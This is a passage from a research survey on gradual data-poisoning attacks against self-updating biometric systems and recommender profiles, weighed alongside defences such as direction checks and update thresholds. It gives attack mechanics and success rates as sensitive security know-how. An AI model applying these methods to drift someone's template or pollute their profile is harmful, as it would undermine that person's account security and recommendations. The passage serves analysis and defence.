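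This explanation is plausible, but the Oxford team didn't test its own networks with a fixed window. The two systems also recognised faces in very different ways, which may account for part of the gap.

If the explanation is right, keeping all data slows the attack down but also makes its result last longer. A system that keeps everything can accept both the attacker and the owner for a long time, so the owner has little reason to enrol again. A fixed window tends to let the attacker in sooner, but the phone then keeps refusing its owner, who will probably enrol again and so erase the poisoned reference.

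### When the attacker doesn't have the network

The success rates in the table are for an attacker who has a copy of the face network. An attacker without a copy has to work out the inputs on a different network, and they may not have the same effect on the real one.

*Biometric Backdoors* reports the attack's success rate for every pairing of four networks: the original three and a second FaceNet trained on different pictures. After ten attempts, the rate ranged from 5% to 30%, averaging around 15%. A network's ordinary error rate was a poor predictor of how well it resisted the attack (the correlation was only −0.18).

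The target system rejected every input in about 85% of the attacker-victim pairs. In only about 2%, it accepted some inputs but too few for the attacker to complete the attack within ten attempts. Getting a first input accepted is therefore the hard part, and an attacker who manages that will usually succeed.

Even 15% may be too high for a complete outsider. The simulated attacker estimated how far each input should go by first practising on other people's references on the target system. Someone who had never had access to such a system would have to guess this distance.

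### Typing rhythm

In 2012, the year of the first face experiment, Wang, Serwadda and colleagues tried gradual poisoning on several of the best typing verifiers (*Transforming animals in a cyber-behavioral biometric menagerie with Frog-Boiling attacks*). The false samples at first resembled the owner's rhythm, then moved in small steps towards a chosen target.

The attack raised the verifiers' equal error rates from between 9.9% and 18.9% to between 19.1% and 63.6%, depending on the target. An equal error rate above 50% means that, at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally likely, the system is more likely to accept an impostor than the owner. Wang (2020) later returned to the attack in a doctoral dissertation and again reported that it succeeded against typing verifiers.

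Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi (2013), in *A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems*, consider the 2012 attack realistic but think its results are overestimated. The system that Wang and colleagues attacked added every accepted sample to the reference, and a better one would apply a stricter test before updating.

This criticism of the numbers is fair, but a stricter update threshold only makes each step smaller. The 2012 face verifier had a very strict threshold, and attackers still replaced most of its references within 20 samples.

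Giot and colleagues' own experiments show the drawbacks of strictness. They used recordings of 51 people who each typed the same password 400 times over eight sessions, and mixed in samples from other people in the dataset. These impostors typed the password without trying to imitate anyone. Their share of all attempts ranged from 30% to 80%.

With a loose update threshold, the system kept out more than 90% of impostor samples as long as impostors made no more than half of the attempts. When they made 60% or more, it let in a growing share of impostor samples each session, although nobody was steering the reference. Even then, it recognised people better than a system that never updated.

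With a strict threshold, the system accepted less than 0.1% of impostor samples for template updates, but it also rejected more than 84% of the genuine ones. Its accuracy was only slightly better than with no updates.

Random impostors can also reverse the ranking of the two update rules. Pisani, in *A study on user-specific threshold configuration for keystroke dynamics* (2024), used the typing of 51 people in one dataset and 99 in another, with impostors making 30% of the attempts. In the first dataset, with a fixed acceptance threshold, the results were:

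| Update rule | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never updates | 23.8% | 21.4% |
| Keeps all samples | 31.2% | 4.0% |
| Discards the oldest sample | 14.0% | 9.7% |

Keeping every sample let in more than twice as many impostors as discarding old samples. It also gave the highest false accept rate on the second dataset. This is probably because a mistaken update stays in the reference forever if the system never discards anything, while a sliding window eventually drops it.

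Forgetting therefore repairs accidental errors but makes deliberate drift easier. A designer who tests only with random impostors, as in much of this research, could choose the rule that is weaker against a patient attacker.

*Vulnerability of Adaptive Strategies of Keystroke Dynamics Based Authentication* compares random impostors with three kinds of deliberate attack on a keystroke authentication system that updates itself. Replayed and artificially generated typing did the most damage, especially when false samples outnumbered genuine ones. Attacks from a single person were also more harmful than attacks from a mixture of people, as one would expect of drift, since one person's samples all pull the reference the same way, while samples from many people partly cancel out.

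### Voice, touch and gait

There is less evidence on other behaviour, and most of it concerns different attacks. *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication* (2022) considers an attacker who corrupts a voice reference when a user registers or updates an account, an attack that could happen in a single step. It also notes that an adult's voice is quite stable, so a voice system may need fewer updates than a face system. This would give an attacker fewer opportunities. However, some voice systems do update themselves, and *Biometric Backdoors* gives Apple's Siri as an example.

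*GANTouch* (2022) cites research on attacks that imitate how someone swipes a screen or walks. These attacks deceive a verifier at the time of verification. If the verifier also learned from the samples it accepted, a good imitation could be the first step of a gradual attack, but its success doesn't show that the later steps would work.

Some recent designs rely less on a fixed threshold. In *LABBA*, Halim, Chekole and Zhou (2026) identify people by the sound of their breath as they blow on a phone, using a language model to assess whether a new recording fits the enrolled ones. This flexibility could make a system more tolerant of genuine change, but might also make it harder to calculate how far each step can go. They list attacks on stored templates as threats but don't list gradual drift separately.

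### How realistic is the attack?

An attacker needs access to the sensor, which for a phone means holding the victim's device on several occasions or for one fairly long session. A partner, flatmate or colleague could do this more easily than a thief, who only needs to get in once.

The attacker's inputs also have to get past any liveness detection, a check for fakes that might, for faces, look for blinking. The 2012 study suggested that an attacker could present printed pictures to the camera. The Oxford team objects that someone who can get a printed picture past the liveness check could use a picture of the victim every time, so poisoning would be pointless.

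This objection seems too strong. Each false sample does unlock the device, so the attacker has access from the start, and poisoning matters mainly to someone who wants repeated access. But a poisoned reference lets the attacker in later without any equipment, and it would keep working even if the manufacturer improved the liveness check.

Liveness checks can fail, too. Roli and colleagues mention a European research project, TABULA RASA, that deceived systems based on faces, fingerprints, speech and gait. Those were single deceptions, but a gradual attack requires a series of them.

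Limits on failed attempts are a weak obstacle to an attacker who has the network. Face ID, for example, asks for the passcode after five failures. In the Oxford experiments with a known network, the systems accepted about 80% of the inputs the attacker chose using the practice runs, so five refusals in a row should be rare. The limit would be far more useful against attackers who don't have the network, most of whom never get a single input accepted.

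*Biometric Backdoors* tested its attacks by altering pictures from the dataset and feeding them to the networks, not by attacking a physical device. It limited the alterations to ones that a person could in principle present to a camera, but images from a real camera also vary with angle, distance and light. The paper says that poisoning needs finer control than ordinary impersonation. An impersonator's sample can fall anywhere inside the accepted region, whereas the success of a gradual attack depends on exactly where each sample falls.

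The simulations also favored the attacker because neither the 2012 face study nor *Biometric Backdoors* let the owner use the system during the attack, so no genuine samples pulled the reference back. Both started with newly enrolled references of ten pictures, whereas most phones have been in use for a long time. If a system averages every sample it has accepted and already holds 1,000 pictures of its owner, an attacker would need about 100 times as many false samples as in these experiments. A system that compares each face with the nearest stored sample would not gain this protection with age.

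## Which checks protect a biometric template, and what do they cost?

The simplest protection is a stricter update threshold, so that a system learns only from the samples it matches best. The 2012 face verifier computes its match score as 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is a sample's distance from the centre. An update threshold of 0.5 therefore admits samples up to a distance of 1, while a threshold of 0.8 admits them only up to 0.25. Suppose the reference starts with ten samples and an attacker wants to move the centre by a distance of 1. The stricter threshold raises the minimum number of false samples needed from 10 to 40 if the system always keeps ten samples, and from 18 to 536 if it keeps them all.

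The owner's samples have to pass the same threshold, however, and they may pass less often than the attacker's. The very strict threshold that Biggio and colleagues chose stopped updates altogether for most owners but didn't stop the attacks. The simulated attackers could place each sample exactly at the edge of what the rule allowed, whereas an owner's picture varies with light, angle and expression. A real camera would make the attacker's samples somewhat less precise, so a strict threshold probably helps more than this simulation suggests.

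Even a strict threshold tests each sample separately, but adversarial drift only shows up across several. Researchers in Cagliari and Oxford have each proposed a check that covers a series of updates.

### Checking how far the centre moves

*Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) shows how to counter an attack that gradually compromises the templates of an adaptive face recognition system. *Biometric Backdoors* describes the method, called template sanitization. The system draws a sphere around the current template and monitors the next *k* updates. If they quickly move the template's centre outside the sphere, the system discards them and restores the earlier centre.

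The method assumes that genuine updates vary in direction, while false ones all go the same way. In an invented example, the reference has ten samples, *k* = 5 and the sphere has a radius of 0.3 acceptance radii. An attacker who moves the centre by 0.1 radii per sample gets it out of the sphere on the fourth sample. If the owner's samples also lie a full radius from the centre, but in random directions, their effects partly cancel out, and five samples typically move the centre by only about 0.22 radii. The system would undo the attack and keep the owner's updates.

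The Oxford team accepts that sanitization can stop a poisoning attack, but objects that its inventors never measured how many genuine updates it would also reject. Beards, head pose and age can move a face's samples in a consistent direction. In the team's data, one man's pictures with a moustache clustered some way from his other pictures.

The arithmetic supports the objection, at least for sudden changes. If a man shaves and his new samples centre on a point one radius from the old centre, four of them move the centre by about 0.34 radii, which is also outside the sphere. The system restores the old centre, but the man is still clean-shaven, so his next samples cause another reset. A beard that grows over several weeks should cause less trouble because it moves the centre very little in any five updates.

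That tolerance for slow change is also a weakness. If the system draws each new sphere around the current template, the sphere moves with the template. Much like the original update rule, sanitization then limits how fast the template can drift but not how far, although it forces an attacker to use more samples.

### Checking which way the updates point

The Oxford team proposed a different test, partly because the existing protections didn't suit its systems. For example, the false-alarm reset described by Kloft and Laskov relies on a rise in how often the system rejects the owner, and that rate hardly rose in the Oxford experiments.

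The new test ignores how far the updates move the template and looks only at their direction. For each new sample, the system draws an arrow between the sample and the centre of the owner's template. It then computes the cosine of the angle between one arrow and the next:

cos *θ* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the arrows for two consecutive updates, **a** · **b** is their dot product, and |**a**| and |**b**| are their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The system flags a pair of updates when the cosine exceeds a threshold.

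This works better in a face network's feature space than it would in two dimensions. FaceNet describes a face with 512 numbers, and two random directions in 512 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. Real pictures of one person don't vary at random, but two updates that both point towards the same stranger still stand out. Smaller steps don't hide the pattern, because the formula divides by the lengths of the updates.

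To find out how often honest users would trigger the test, the team grouped each victim's pictures by something likely to shift the face consistently: facial hair, glasses or sunglasses, a three-year age span, or a similar head pose. Software assigned the labels. Treating each group as a series of genuine updates gave 1,132,994 updates in all, which the team compared with the false updates from its own attack. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the test misses false pairs as often as it flags genuine ones.

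| What the genuine pictures shared | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Head pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All groups together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Glasses, especially sunglasses, caused the most trouble. The team thinks this is because sunglasses were rare in the training pictures, so the networks hadn't learned to ignore them as they had learned to ignore pose and age.

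With the threshold set at the equal error rate, the test caught more than 99% of attacks at the second false sample, the earliest point possible because it works by comparing two samples. At that point the system accepted the attacker's undisguised face less than 6% of the time. It then removed the false samples and returned to its earlier state. The test misses 5% to 8% of false pairs overall but fewer than 1% of attacks at the second sample, so most of its misses must come later in the series, where they matter less.

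The 6% figure applies to systems that compare a face with the average of the stored samples. In systems that compare it with the nearest stored sample, one false sample was often enough for the attack to succeed. Even the earliest possible alarm could therefore come too late to prevent a login, though it could still stop the attacker from keeping access.

A manufacturer can't assume that a threshold chosen on one network will work on another. A threshold chosen on FaceNet worked about equally well on ResNet-50, but one chosen on VGG16 gave a false reject rate of 13.9% on ResNet-50, with a rate of 27% for glasses.

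### Would it stop an attacker who knew about it?

*Biometric Backdoors* doesn't evaluate the test against an attacker who disguises the direction of the updates. All the false updates came from the paper's own attack, which was designed to pass the update rule with few refusals and made no attempt at disguise. The 99% figure therefore applies only to an attacker who is unaware of the test or ignores it. An attacker who varied the direction would make less progress with each sample, so the test might still slow the attack.

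The owner also never used the system during these attacks, so the false samples came one after another. On a phone in daily use, genuine unlocks would fall between them, and a test that compares only consecutive updates would find fewer suspicious pairs.

The genuine series was also in an artificial order, because the team shuffled the pictures in each group. On a real phone, consecutive unlocks often happen minutes apart, in the same room and with the same glasses on. Their arrows probably point in more similar directions than those of two shuffled pictures, which would make the false alarm rate higher than the one in the table.

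### What a 7% false alarm rate means on a phone

According to Apple's *Biometric security*, people often unlock their devices more than a hundred times a day. If a phone learned from each of 100 daily unlocks and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the pairs, as FaceNet did, it would raise nearly eight false alarms a day, or about 2,800 a year.

How much this matters depends on what the phone does when an alarm goes off. If it asked for the passcode each time, most people would probably turn the feature off. As a warning of an attack, the alarm would be almost useless, because so few phones are ever attacked that nearly every alarm would be false.

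If the phone silently discards both samples in a pair that the direction test flags, the owner notices nothing. If false alarms occur independently, the phone loses about 15% of genuine updates, or about 27% for someone in new glasses. That is far less than the 84% that a strict threshold discarded in the typing experiments of Giot and colleagues, and the template can still adapt to its owner, only a little more slowly. The direction test therefore seems worth using this way, at least against the attack that its designers tried.

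The system could also wait for several flagged pairs in a row before raising an alarm. If errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 2,200 comparisons, or once every three weeks at 100 unlocks a day. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who wears sunglasses for a day will produce many similar updates in a row. Waiting for a longer run also gives an attacker more time.

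### What phones, headsets and PCs do

Apple and Microsoft describe their update rules only in outline, and neither documents a check on the direction of updates or on the total distance a template has moved. The documented rules, apart from checks for fake faces, eyes or fingers, are as follows.

| System | What leads to an update | Confirmation besides the match | How long the new data lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
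| Face ID, after a match | A successful match of good enough quality | None | A finite number of further matches |
| Face ID, after a near miss | A failed match above a certain quality, followed at once by the passcode | Passcode | Until the user stops matching it, or for a finite number of matches |
| Optic ID | Each successful match | None | No limit given |
| Touch ID | Use of the sensor that reveals more of the fingerprint | None | No limit given |
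| Windows Hello (face) | The user asks for another scan | The request, made after signing in | Until the user removes it |

Face ID's first route depends only on the match decision, like the template self-update in the experiments, but the new data expires after a number of matches that Apple doesn't publish. *Biometric Backdoors* cites Face ID as a reason for studying systems that keep every accepted sample, but Apple's current description doesn't fit that model. An attacker who poisoned Face ID would probably have to keep renewing the false data, whereas in the Oxford simulations it was permanent.

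Face ID stores the enrolment data as well as later additions, but Apple does not say which of these a new addition has to match, so it is unclear whether expiry also limits how far the template can drift. If every addition has to match the enrolment data, it can lie at most one acceptance radius from that data, and a face that matches the addition can lie at most two radii away, which would put a firm limit on drift. If a new addition only has to match an earlier one, each can build on the last, and the drift can continue for as long as someone renews the data before it expires.

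The second route handles larger changes, such as the shaved beard. The passcode is a much better safeguard than a closer match would be, because it doesn't depend on resemblance to the template. It also adds almost no work for the owner, who has to type the passcode anyway once the phone has refused their face. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025) confirms that both routes were still in use in December 2025.

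Passcode confirmation protects against strangers better than against people who live with the phone's owner. A teenager who resembles a parent, borrows the parent's phone and types the passcode after a face scan narrowly fails meets every condition for a template update, without intending an attack. A deliberate attacker who knows the passcode can already open the phone, so they gain little from poisoning the template except access that might survive a change of passcode.

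Someone who doesn't know the passcode also faces a time limit. According to Apple, an iPhone requires the passcode if nobody has used it to unlock the phone for six and a half days and Face ID hasn't unlocked the phone for four hours. This is a serious obstacle for a thief, but a flatmate can wait for the owner to enter the passcode.

Optic ID, the iris recognition in Apple's Vision Pro headset, has the most permissive rule of the five. Apple says it updates the enrolled template after each successful authentication, and mentions no expiry date or second form of confirmation. The updates are meant to handle changes in lighting, which alter pupil size and the visible part of the iris. Because these changes are temporary, a system could in principle cover many of them by enrolling people under several levels of light, and would then need fewer updates. Touch ID also extends its map of a fingerprint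 during use, as the sensor finds new parts that overlap with those already mapped.

Under Apple's documented rules, only the match decision and anti-spoofing checks keep a false sample from changing an Optic ID or Touch ID template. This doesn't show that either system is easy to poison. An attacker would still need a series of fake irises or fingerprints that pass the anti-spoofing checks, and Apple may apply limits that it doesn't describe.

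Windows Hello lets the user decide when to update a face template. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* advises people to scan their face again if they start or stop wearing glasses or change their facial hair. The "Improve recognition" option adds the new scan to the old ones. Users who remove the old scan first keep only the new one. Microsoft describes no automatic update, and *Biometric Backdoors* reports that Windows Hello asks for the PIN or password before it updates a template. Ordinary sign-ins therefore shouldn't make the template drift, whoever is in front of the camera.

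The drawback is that the owner has to notice that recognition is getting worse and find the right setting. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* says most people should need to enrol only once per device, with extra scans for those who sometimes wear certain glasses, whose faces have changed a lot, or who use the device in sunshine. This seems reasonable on a PC, where the owner can type a PIN instead, but it would be more of a nuisance on a phone that someone unlocks a hundred times a day.

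Extra scans also make false matches slightly more likely, because an impostor needs to match only one of them. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry group's rules for certifying login devices, addresses the same problem for people who enrol several fingers. If one finger has a false accept rate of *p*, then *B* fingers have a rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*B*, which is roughly *B* times as high when *p* is small. Microsoft gives a rate below 1 in 100,000 for face recognition, so five scans at that rate would have a combined rate of at most about 5 in 100,000. The true rate is probably lower, since scans of one face are more alike than prints of different fingers.

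### What the standards require

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal agencies, allow a system to update a template with samples from ordinary logins to keep up with changes in a person. The system must erase those samples as soon as it has made the update, and the device or service provider must set and enforce a time limit for adaptation. NIST doesn't specify that limit or how much a template may change.

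The effect of the time limit depends on how a provider interprets it. If it limits how long a template may keep adapting, people will eventually have to enrol again, which ends any drift. If it limits only how long the system may take to learn from a sample, it protects privacy but does nothing against drift.

Deleting biometric samples promptly protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct. A system that keeps only an average of the samples can restore an earlier version of that average, as template sanitization does, but it can't remove individual false samples a month later because it no longer has them.

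NIST's guidelines reduce what an attacker can gain from a poisoned template. NIST accepts biometrics only in combination with a physical device, so the attacker must also have the device.

The FIDO Alliance acknowledges in its rules that the false accept rate from certification tests does not measure resistance to a dedicated attack. Laboratories separately test systems against 14 types of fakes, and a system may accept at most 7% or 15% of attempts with each type, depending on the certification level.

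A 7% limit gives more protection against gradual poisoning than against a single break-in. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, an attacker would need about 14 attempts to get one fake accepted and about 143 to get ten accepted, and a phone that asks for the passcode after five failures would interrupt the series many times. But real attempts aren't independent. Someone who has found a kind of fake that fools a particular sensor can probably fool it again, so later fakes may take little extra effort.

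## How can false feedback change what a recommender believes about a user?

Unlike a phone, which compares a face with the stored template before learning from it, a recommender usually doesn't check a click against the user's profile, because an unexpected click may simply be a new interest. An outsider can therefore try to change someone's taste profile without imitating that person. The false click only has to reach the account's history, and its effect then depends on how the system turns that history into recommendations.

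### How a click changes the profile

Many systems use matrix factorisation, which stores each user and each item as a vector, or list of numbers. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes the method. The system predicts a rating by multiplying the user's vector **x** by the item's vector **y**, number by number, and adding up the results (**x** · **y**). It fits all the vectors together so that its predictions are close to the ratings it already has, with a penalty *λ* that discourages large values in the vectors. It then recommends the unseen items with the highest predicted ratings.

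For example, suppose each vector has just two numbers, one for football and one for woodworking. Each clip belongs to only one subject, each view counts as a rating of 1, and *λ* is 1. If the item vectors stay fixed, a user who has watched *k* clips on a subject gets a value of *k*/(*k* + 1) for it. A user who has watched 100 football clips has a football value of 0.99. One false woodworking view raises the woodworking value from 0 to 0.5, and three raise it to 0.75, however much football the user has watched. In a simple average of all the views, three false views out of 103 would count for only 3%.

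Real vectors have many more numbers, and most items involve several of them, so old ratings usually limit the change more than in this example. But a long history may give little protection against a false interest in something the user has never looked at.

Sequential recommenders keep an ordered list of a user's recent items, and a neural network uses that list to predict the next one. Each new click is added to the end. Once the list reaches its maximum length, often 50 or 200 items in experiments, each new click also removes the oldest item, as in a biometric system with a sliding window. The prediction depends on the order of the items as well as on which items are in the list, so the effect of a false click can depend on what comes before and after it.

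### Polluting one history or inventing users

Profile pollution inserts false activity into one real user's history, which distorts the service's model of that user. Fake-profile injection, also called shilling, adds invented users whose activity makes an item look more popular, or more closely related to other items, than it is. In matrix factorisation, profile pollution directly changes the user's vector **x**. Fake profiles mainly change the item's vector **y**, so the item rises in many users' recommendation lists even though their own vectors hardly change.

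Researchers often discuss profile pollution and fake-profile injection together as attacks on recommenders. *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders* (2022) distinguishes them by whether the attacker alters existing profiles or adds fake ones. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) distinguishes them by when they act, since pollution affects a recommender in use and fake profiles affect its training. The second distinction no longer holds when a service retrains on its users' histories, because a polluted history then becomes training data.

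Misleading a service about one account is easier than misleading it about an item for everyone. In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to make YouTube suggest one video beside another by visiting the two in sequence for a week. Without logging in, they changed the suggestions everyone saw for 7 of 100 pairs. With nine logged-in accounts, they changed the suggestions each account saw for an average of 68% of pairs. The gap was smaller on the Chinese shopping site Taobao (30% without logging in and 44% with) and in the 360 app market (82% and 88%), while the method almost always failed on the review site Yelp (0% and 4%).

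### Pollution on YouTube, Google and Amazon

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) reports the broadest test on real services, which polluted users' histories on YouTube, Google's search engine and Amazon. When a user visited an unrelated web page, the page made the user's browser send false views or searches to the service. The service recorded them as the user's own because they came from the user's browser, and it didn't check whether the user had clicked anything.

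| History the service used | What counted as success | Success rate | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, new accounts | A promoted video among the suggestions | 100% | Not measured |
| YouTube, 22 volunteers' accounts | The same, at each of three viewings | 64% | Not measured |
| Google, recent searches | A first-page result moved up | 44% | Four searches or ten minutes |
| Google, long-term searches | The same, and still there after 20 other searches | 17% | 72 of 100 survived 60 more search terms |
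| Amazon, latest views and searches | A best-selling product on the home page | About 78% | Until newer activity replaced it |

The results fit the theory of fixed and growing references fairly well. Amazon based one of its lists on the latest search alone, so a single false search replaced the list's entire input, and the next real search would undo the effect. Google's long-term profile was harder to change but held the change for longer. The 17% figure also overstates the attack's success, because the team tried up to 25 sets of search terms for each page and kept the best. Results that started on the second or third page were even harder to move. The long-term attack brought fewer than 1% of them to the first page, compared with 28% for the short-term attack.

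A real history gave some protection. On ten volunteers' Google accounts, 97% of the short-term attacks that had worked on new accounts still worked, but only 78% of the long-term ones did. Among ten YouTube volunteers who shared their histories, attacks were generally less effective on those who had watched more videos. One exception, a volunteer with nearly 3,500 views, saw a promoted video almost 80% of the time. Xing and colleagues found that this person's usual recommendations were shorter than the promoted videos, and YouTube seemed to favour longer ones. The other items competing for the same place in the list can therefore matter as much as the amount of genuine data.

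Zhang and colleagues later repeated the YouTube attack by a different route, altering unencrypted web pages on their way to the browser. They used nine accounts of their own, and the attack worked much better on the five whose watch history they had deleted first. On Taobao, none of 50 promoted products appeared on the home page in 100 checks. The team attributes this to Taobao filling that part of the page with products it wants to sell. The user's profile may have changed anyway, since the test could only detect changes that appeared on the screen.

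These services have changed a lot since then, and even in 2013 Xing and colleagues called their attacks fragile because each service could stop them with fairly simple measures. The success rates are so a poor guide to today's risk. The experiments are still useful because they used real services and, in part, real people's histories, while later work has mostly used public datasets.

### Pollution of sequential recommenders

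Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, tested four sequential recommenders on five datasets. They estimated which items would most promote a chosen target item if added to each user's history, added them, and retrained the recommender. They added two items per history in the smaller film dataset, where histories averaged 165 items, and one in the games and beauty datasets. The table shows how many users had the target in their top ten recommendations, averaged over 15 random targets, with the range across the four recommenders.

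| Dataset | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Films (ML-1M) | 12.6–14.7% | 36.4–48.7% |
| Films (ML-20M) | 15.0–17.3% | 20.0–32.0% |
| Games (Steam) | 12.2–15.9% | 24.5–35.5% |
| Beauty products | 10.3–14.3% | 25.8–43.2% |
| Music (LastFM) | 14.7–16.4% | 20.0–42.1% |

Two false items in 165 is about 1%, which in the centroid model could move a reference by only about 0.01 radii. This isn't a fair comparison, because the attacker here knew the recommender and its training data and polluted every user's history. Retraining then changed both the shared network and each person's list, and the results don't separate the two effects. They are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a user if only that user's history changed.

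The percentages before the attack also look too high. With 12,101 beauty products and ten places in each list, a random product should appear in about 0.08% of lists, not 10% or more. The study probably ranked each target against a small sample of products instead of the whole catalogue, as many studies in this field do. The differences between attack methods may still hold, but a real shop is unlikely to show a promoted product to 40% of its customers.

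For the least popular fifth of items, the ranking score (on a scale from 0 to 1) stayed at or below 0.014 after Du and colleagues' attack in 19 of the 20 combinations of recommender and dataset. These results don't really support their conclusion that the attack works for popular and unpopular items alike.

The attack also made every recommender less accurate. On the smaller film dataset, one recommender's top ten included what the user actually chose next in 54.5% of cases, down from 69.7%. An operator would probably notice such a drop, but polluting a single account would barely change the site's average.

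More recent work tries to make pollution harder to spot. Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, say that earlier methods noticeably shift the pattern of a history, so they limit how far a polluted history may differ from the original. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, similarly say that modern defences easily detect the inconsistent histories earlier methods produce. Both try to keep the false activity close to what the user could plausibly have done, the same constraint that an acceptance radius imposes on a false face.

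### How many fake users does it take?

Fake-profile attacks now need fewer fake accounts. In 2020, Fang and colleagues added fake users equal to 0.5% of the real users in a Yelp dataset, and a random target item then reached the recommendation lists of 150 times as many real users. On a site with a million users, an attack of that size would still take 5,000 fake accounts.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, reduced the share of fake users to 0.1% and 0.05%. Their fake users promote an item that the intended audience will accept more easily than the real target, and also interact with the target, so the recommender learns to connect the two. On a dataset of Amazon book buyers, adding ten fake users to about 22,000 real ones raised the share of the intended audience who saw the target in their top 20 recommendations from zero to 1.14%. Five fake users raised it to 0.38%. An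 earlier attack produced no increase with either five or ten fake users.

The gain is small in absolute terms. The main results for this dataset are all multiples of about 0.095%, which would fit an audience of about 1,050 people. If that is right, ten fake users reached 12 real ones. The people in this audience also had similar habits, and with a random audience the figure fell to 0.40%. On a film dataset, a single fake user seemed to raise exposure from 5.82% to 6.20%, but two runs without an attack differed by more than that.

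Mao and colleagues accept that a real platform would add obstacles, such as checks on new accounts and the timing of activity. Their work shows that a recommender can learn a false connection from very little data. Because the readers' own histories stay intact, it doesn't show that the recommender has misjudged any particular user.

### Does a false interest reinforce itself?

A recommender's suggestions influence the clicks it later learns from, so one false click could in principle lead to real ones. Whether this happens should depend mostly on how the user responds. Suppose a feed mirrors the user's recent history, and a false interest makes up a share *s* of both. If the user clicks on that subject *a* times as readily as on others, the chance that the next click falls on it is

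*as* / (*as* + 1 − *s*).

If a recommender shows items in proportion to a user's click history, and 10% of that history is false, a user who is equally willing to click on everything keeps the false share at 10% on average. If the user is half as willing to click on items matching the false interest as on other items, those items make up 5.3% of new clicks, so the false interest fades. If the user is twice as willing, they make up 18.2%, and it grows. A recommender that gives the best places to the highest-scoring items would amplify small differences more.

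There is some recent evidence that the loop can work. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated a social network whose user was a language model that read posts and liked some of them. The system scored each post by multiplying its similarity to the user's written profile by a like score:

score = similarity to profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five likes)

Each like raised the scores of similar posts. The attacker added posts in five stages, starting close to the user's profile and moving further from it at each stage. The recommender then selected posts that were too far from the profile to have qualified without this feedback loop.

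The theory in *The Like Trap* also puts a limit on the drift. Let *c* be the profile similarity of the weakest ordinary post that still qualifies for the feed. A false post almost identical to the user's recent likes gets a like score of nearly 2, so with profile similarity *s* it scores about 2*s*. The ordinary post resembles those likes less and scores about *c*(1 + *cs*). The false post can win only if

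*s* ≥ *c* / (2 − *c*²).

If *c* is 0.8, the loop lets false posts drop from 0.8 to about 0.59. They can't drop further because the written profile stays the same whatever the user likes. This limits drift in much the same way as comparing each new face with the original enrolment. A system that rewrote the profile from recent likes would lose that protection.

The simulation favours the attacker. It covers one user at a time and leaves out the effects of popularity and recency. The attacker designed the posts to appeal to a language model, which corresponds to a high value of *a* above. A person who finds the posts dull may scroll past them, but the result could apply fairly directly to people who let an AI agent run their social media accounts.

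Other evidence suggests that false signals often fade. On Google, the short-term effect was gone after four searches, and 28 of 100 long-term effects had disappeared after 60 unrelated search terms. According to Xing and colleagues, YouTube in 2013 gave weight only to videos that people had watched for a long time, so suggestions that the user ignored did not reinforce the false interest. But none of these tests tracked what users clicked on afterwards, so they measured how false signals fade without the feedback that might have sustained them.

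Very little of this work tests slow manipulation over weeks. The 2013 attacks delivered all their false activity within minutes. Du and colleagues alter a dataset once and retrain, as do Mao and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues repeated the same YouTube visits for a week, rather than moving gradually towards a distant goal. Of the seven pairs that worked for everyone, four did so on the first day and the last only on the seventh, so longer tests might find more. *The Like Trap* tests gradual movement over 400 rounds, but with a simulated user. The limit set by the attacker's share of the data is still only a prediction for a real person's profile.

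### Filtering and robust training

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 46 papers on defence and sorted the methods into two types. Filtering is meant to remove false data before training. Robust training is meant to reduce the effect of false data that remains, for example by giving less weight to low-confidence data.

Filters tend to work against the attacks their designers had in mind. Fang and colleagues trained a program to tell fake users from real ones, and it worked against older attacks but missed a large fraction of the fake users from their own. Mao and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a random fake user is rated more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. An existing detector scored at most 0.22 against their attack, so it usually rated the fake users less suspicious than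 the real ones. An operator who knew this could reverse the ranking and do fairly well. A simple check on which items occur together scored 0.72. When the attacker used the telltale pair of items in only 30% of the fake profiles, the score fell to 0.61, but the target's exposure also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

When fake accounts are rare, even an accurate filter for them would flag mostly real users. Suppose a site has a million real users and 500 fake ones, and its filter catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 1% of the real users. It would flag 450 fake accounts and 10,000 real ones. The real users it flags are likely to be people with unusual habits, such as a teacher who buys books for several age groups or someone with two unrelated hobbies. If the site ignores their data, they and others who share their tastes get worse recommendations.

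Filtering out fake users doesn't help much against profile pollution, because the polluted account belongs to a real person and most of its history is genuine. Removing the whole account would penalize the victim, so a filter would have to identify individual false clicks, with much less data to judge each one.

Robust training has the same drawback as a strict update threshold. Giving less weight to surprising clicks slows an attacker, but it also slows the system's response to a viewer who has just taken up woodworking. The system could make up for this by asking users about new interests, though most people would probably tire of the questions.

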